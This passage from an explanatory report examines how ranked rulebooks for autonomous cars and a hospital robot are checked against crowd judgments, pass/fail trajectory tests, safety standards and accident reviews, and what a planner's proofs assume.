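Experts had written a 14-rule rulebook without seeing this data. The researchers combined the workers' answers into one score for each drive. The rulebook and the scores ranked the same drive higher in 78.9% of the pairs that the rulebook could compare. The median worker agreed with the combined scores 84.1% of the time.

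For the 118 pairs that the rulebook left incomparable, the researchers used a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that a program had learned from the data. The table shows how often the rulebook and the tree together matched the crowd.

| Share of workers who chose the same drive | Pairs | Matches with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 180 | 57.4% |
| 60% to 70% | 146 | 66.2% |
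| 70% to 80% | 325 | 72.4% |
| 80% to 90% | 268 | 75.4% |
| More than 90% | 763 | 86.8% |

*ScenicRules* (2026) presents a newer rulebook that disagreed with the same crowd on about 20% of pairs. The paper attributes much of this to variation in human judgment, since even the median worker disagreed with the crowd on about 16%. But such variation can hardly explain all the disagreement with the crowd. At the rates in the table, the older rulebook and its decision tree made about 380 errors, and about 100 of them were on pairs where more than 90% of the workers agreed.

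By looking at individual pairs, Helou and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to particular faults:

- A clearance was too strict. The rulebook favoured a car that changed lanes to stay clear of pedestrians on the pavement. All 14 workers preferred the car that did not.
- A score gave too little weight to speed. Of 34 workers, 33 preferred a drive with a worse score for clearance from pedestrians on the road, because the car in the other drive was going much faster.
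- A rule was missing. Nothing required the car to give way to a pedestrian on a crosswalk.
- The priority was too strict. One car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which broke a higher-ranked rule. All 14 workers preferred the second car.

For the last fault, they suggest ignoring a violation of the higher rule if it is below a threshold learned from data. That seems reasonable for a rule against straying over a line. It would be dangerous for a rule against hitting people, where the threshold would depend on how a group of people had voted on a set of videos.

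A method that matches the crowd more often isn't necessarily safer. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, matched the crowd on 82.3% of pairs after training on the data. But in one pair, where the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, both the random forest and a simpler learned model that used weights favoured hitting the pedestrian. The rulebook favoured hitting the vehicle, as did 29 of the 34 workers. This error lowers the percentage by the same amount as a mistake about lane position, so a designer should count errors separately for each level of the ranking.

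### What to do when people disagree

Some disagreements come from the test videos, which did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something. Two workers with the same values could therefore give different answers. Helou and colleagues recommend asking people to comment on each choice, which would let the designer distinguish disagreements caused by unclear videos from real differences in values.

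Other disagreements are between groups. Suppose the hospital asks 20 nurses and 20 patients to choose between P1, which crowds patients, and P2, which crosses the restricted ward. If 18 nurses and 5 patients choose P1, most nurses want P1 and most patients want P2, but the combined total of 23 to 17 looks like ordinary variation. The hospital should report the groups separately and give particular weight to the views of the people who bear the risk. *The Reasonable Crowd* consulted only experienced drivers, so its results may not reflect the views of people who never drive.

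Survey respondents may also prefer behavior that breaks the law. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80. Keeping to the limit and keeping up with traffic may each make an accident more likely. A survey can show the regulator that the rule and the practice conflict, but a manufacturer can't treat it as permission to ignore the rule.

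*ScenicRules* also describes tuning the priorities separately for each situation to match the crowd's judgments. In one situation, the tuned rulebook ranked making the car's intentions clear to others above rules that improve safety. This tuning is useful for finding situations that a single ranking fits badly, but it works poorly for writing the final ranking because the robot also needs priorities for situations that nobody has shown to a crowd.

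If nearly everyone rejects the plan that the rules put first, the designer should look for a fault in the rules. If people are evenly split, the hospital can treat the two rules like any other unranked pair. If someone could get hurt, the hospital has to settle such a pair before the robot runs.

### Testing the driving against the rules

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* describes a pass/fail test for a trajectory that a car has already driven or might drive. The tester needs the trajectory, the ranked rules and a record of how everyone else moved. The test has four steps:

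1. Score the trajectory on every rule. If it breaks none, it passes.
2. Otherwise, find the most important class of rules that it breaks.
3. Run the paper's relaxation controller in the same scene, and let it relax only that class and the classes below it.
4. If the controller finds a trajectory that is better under the ranking, the original trajectory fails. Otherwise, it passes.

In the paper's case of a gap between a parked vehicle and a moving one, the controller had to relax the minimum speed rule and scored 0.539 on it, where lower is better. The researchers then drew a trajectory by hand that broke only the same rule, the least important of the eight, and scored 0.682. A better trajectory would have to keep every rule or break only that one by less. The controller's trajectory broke only that one by less, so the hand-drawn trajectory failed because its car drove more slowly than necessary.

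In another case, the hand-drawn trajectory came slightly too close to a moving vehicle (a score of 0.01) and left its lane slightly (0.025). The alternative kept clear of the vehicle and left its lane by about as much, but it violated the minimum speed rule by a large margin (0.742). The hand-drawn trajectory failed because clearance ranks above minimum speed. Many passengers would probably still prefer it, just as the 14 workers preferred a small violation of a higher rule to a large violation of a lower one. The test assumes the ranking is right, so it can't show that the ranking is wrong.

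The test is also very strict, since even a slightly better trajectory is enough for a failure. The paper suggests a third verdict, "provisional pass", which would lead to a closer look.

A failure is easier to trust than a pass because anyone can inspect the better trajectory and check its scores. A pass shows only that this controller found no better trajectory, and the controller may have missed one because it looks ahead so little.

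The controller in the test also knows in advance how everyone will move, while a real car knows only what its sensors detect. The researchers built another version that could detect objects only within 20 m. In a slightly altered form of the first case, it scored 0.622 on minimum speed, compared with 0.441 for the controller that knew everything. A car with limited sensors would fail the test even if it made the best possible use of them. That result might give a manufacturer a reason to buy better sensors, but it is little evidence of how good the planner is.

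To judge the planner, a reviewer has to compare the plans using only the information the car had at the time, with the risk measures and thresholds the designer chose in advance. The reviewer should also ask whether other people would have acted differently if the car had followed another plan, as pedestrians may when a car slows down.

### Fitting the rules into a safety process

These tests fit into a process the car industry already has. ISO 26262, its main standard for functional safety, covers hazards from electrical and electronic malfunctions. A self-driving car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example because nobody specified what it should do behind a parked vehicle. ISO/PAS 21448, published in 2019, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it specify the intended behaviour, check it in situations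 they know to be hazardous, and search for hazardous situations they don't yet know about.

A rulebook can serve as the specification. Suppose a car has three rules, in descending order of priority: keep clear of other objects, stay in lane, and reach the goal in zero time. No car can satisfy the last rule, but scoring it by the time taken favors plans that reach the goal sooner. When the car comes up behind a parked vehicle, it can stop, squeeze past or steer around it. In a wide lane, it can steer around the vehicle without breaking either of the top two rules, so that plan ranks best. In a narrow lane, steering around breaks the lane rule and squeezing past breaks the clearance rule, so the best plan is to stop forever, which breaks only the lowest-priority rule.

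The developer can find this fault before anyone writes a planner by ranking three sketched paths. One remedy is to require less clearance at low speed, so that the car can get past.

For known hazards, the developer scores the car's driving in each test scene and checks that any violations are consistent with the ranking. The scores also help the developer find unknown hazards, because clearance violations are far more common than collisions. If the car often passes too close to cyclists, the developer can run more tests with cyclists before the car hits one. However, good scores do not show that fatal collisions are rare enough. Showing that takes a great deal of driving, and changing the software late in the process can invalidate the statistics, so the developer should use the scores to find faults early.

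### Reviewing an accident

Suppose a patient complains about the hospital robot, and the log contains only a weighted total of 20. With the original weights, this could mean a 20 cm intrusion, ten seconds in the restricted ward or a two-minute delay. A planner that uses weights could and should record the separate scores as well. But the reviewer would still have to decide whether 100 points per metre was the right weight, a decision that a ranking makes unnecessary.

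The reviewer can then narrow down the cause by comparing the scores that the planner predicted with the scores that somebody measured afterwards:

| Finding | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The planner had a better plan on its list but chose another | The program that compares plans |
| A better plan existed, but the planner never considered it | The search, or its time limit |
| The chosen plan had the best predicted scores, but the measured scores were worse | The model, the sensors or the motors |
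| The predictions were right and no plan was better, but people still object | The rules, their scores or their ranking |

For this to work, the robot has to save the plans it considered, their predicted scores and the version of the rules it was using. The measured scores must come from a separate source, such as a camera in the corridor, because a robot that mistook a patient for a coat stand will log a perfect score on r1.

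### What a planner's proof assumes

Because a planner's proof covers only its model, the hospital has to test the assumptions that connect the model to the corridor.

| Assumption | How it fails | How the failure shows | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the robot's motion | The robot brakes more slowly with a heavy load | Measured paths differ from predicted ones | The same manoeuvres with different loads and floors |
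| The sensors report what is there | They miss a person or take one for an object | The log shows no intrusion, but a camera does | The same trips, scored from the robot's data and from outside cameras |
| The scores measure what matters | A clearance is too large, too small or ignores speed | People prefer the plan with the worse score | Pairs of plans that differ on one rule |
| The rules cover the task | Nobody wrote a rule that the task needs | The best plan is one that staff reject | The winning plans in new scenes, especially those with perfect scores |
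| Other people move as predicted | They react to the robot or appear from behind something | The robot often has to replan or brake hard | People who react, and obstacles in hidden places |
| The planner finishes in time | A crowded scene takes longer to search | Late commands, or more use of the emergency plan | The hardest scenes, on the robot's own computer |
| The robot carries out the plan | Wheels slip, or the robot breaks a rule between two checks | A plan with perfect scores leads to a measured violation | Continuous measurement of the robot's motion |

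In their survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) argue that verifying a real car, rather than a mathematical model of one, requires considering every source of uncertainty. Most of the work they review covers only some sources, such as the movements of other road users or the car's errors in following its path. They also think too little research has been done on checking whether models match real vehicles.

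Strict priority makes some sensor errors more serious. Suppose the robot mistakes a coat stand for a patient and must either pass close to it or cross the restricted ward. Because r1 outranks r2, the robot crosses the ward to give a coat stand more room. If it mistakes a patient for a coat stand, it passes too close to the patient and its log shows no violation. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a similar problem for a car that recognises parked vehicles more reliably than pedestrians, although clearance from pedestrians ranks higher. They say it is unclear how the car should choose its trajectory. Risk measures and thresholds are one way to choose, but they require good estimates of how often the sensors are wrong.

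A safety proof can depend on what another driver does. A developer may prove that a car follows the vehicle ahead safely, assuming that vehicle stays in its lane. If the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one, a collision may already be unavoidable. The car therefore has to keep checking while it drives and allow for obstacles it cannot see.

The experiments in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* illustrate several rows of the table. The controller with limited sensors took about 0.9 seconds for each step on a desktop processor, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 m. The researchers expect better software to shorten one of the slowest calculations. The controller also enforces its rules only at separate moments, not between them. A hospital robot that moves at 1 m/s and checks its clearance twice a second travels 50 cm between checks,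 more than twice the intrusion in P1.

The same paper shows how a missing rule can look like a problem with the scene. The controller with limited sensors stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there, because lane keeping ranked above minimum speed. To compare the two controllers, the researchers moved the parked vehicle slightly away from the middle of the lane. They note that a rule requiring the car to reach its goal would have made this unnecessary. Moving the vehicle was fair for comparing controllers, but in a safety test it would have hidden the missing rule.

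The clearest evidence on whether robots execute plans faithfully comes from Xu and colleagues, whose block-stacking arm failed to complete some plans that the verifier had accepted.

### Do explicit rules make faults easier to find?

Defenders of explicit rules can accept everything in the table. They reply that every robot depends on its sensors, its motors and other people's behaviour, and that explicit rules at least let someone find out what went wrong. Helou and colleagues describe their rulebook as by far the most interpretable of the models they studied.

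There is good evidence that researchers can identify what to change when the fault is in the rules. They traced the mismatches with the crowd to a particular clearance, a particular score and a missing rule about crosswalks, and they traced the car that stopped for good to a missing rule about reaching the goal. Earlier, a checking program found that Caltech's driverless vehicle could ignore a pause command, and an auditor found that a delivery robot's supervisor could abandon its task. The researchers could say what to change in those cases too.

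The learned models in *The Reasonable Crowd* used the same 14 violation scores as the rulebook. One of them simply weighted the scores, and a designer could have used it to find the missing crosswalk rule too. The ranking's advantage is that it lets a reviewer name the rule that decided each choice.

Explicit rules help much less when the fault lies elsewhere. If the sensors miss a patient, a rule about patients cannot reveal the error. Rules also cannot reveal faults in conditions that nobody tested. *The Reasonable Crowd* used two simple maps in sunny weather, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never reacted to the car.

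A designer who finds one wrong priority still has many others to check. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs, and the designer can rank each pair either way or leave it unranked. By Helou and colleagues' formula, that allows up to 3⁹¹ (about 2.6 × 10⁴³) rulebooks. The researchers expect designers to need data as well as traffic law to narrow the choice.

The evidence also comes mostly from researchers examining their own rules or tools. None of these studies measured whether an outsider finds faults faster with ranked rules than without them. A hospital or regulator could test this by planting the same faults in two robots, one with ranked rules and one with weighted rules, and recording the same separate scores for both. It would then ask reviewers who had written neither set of rules to look for the faults, and measure how many they found and how long they took.
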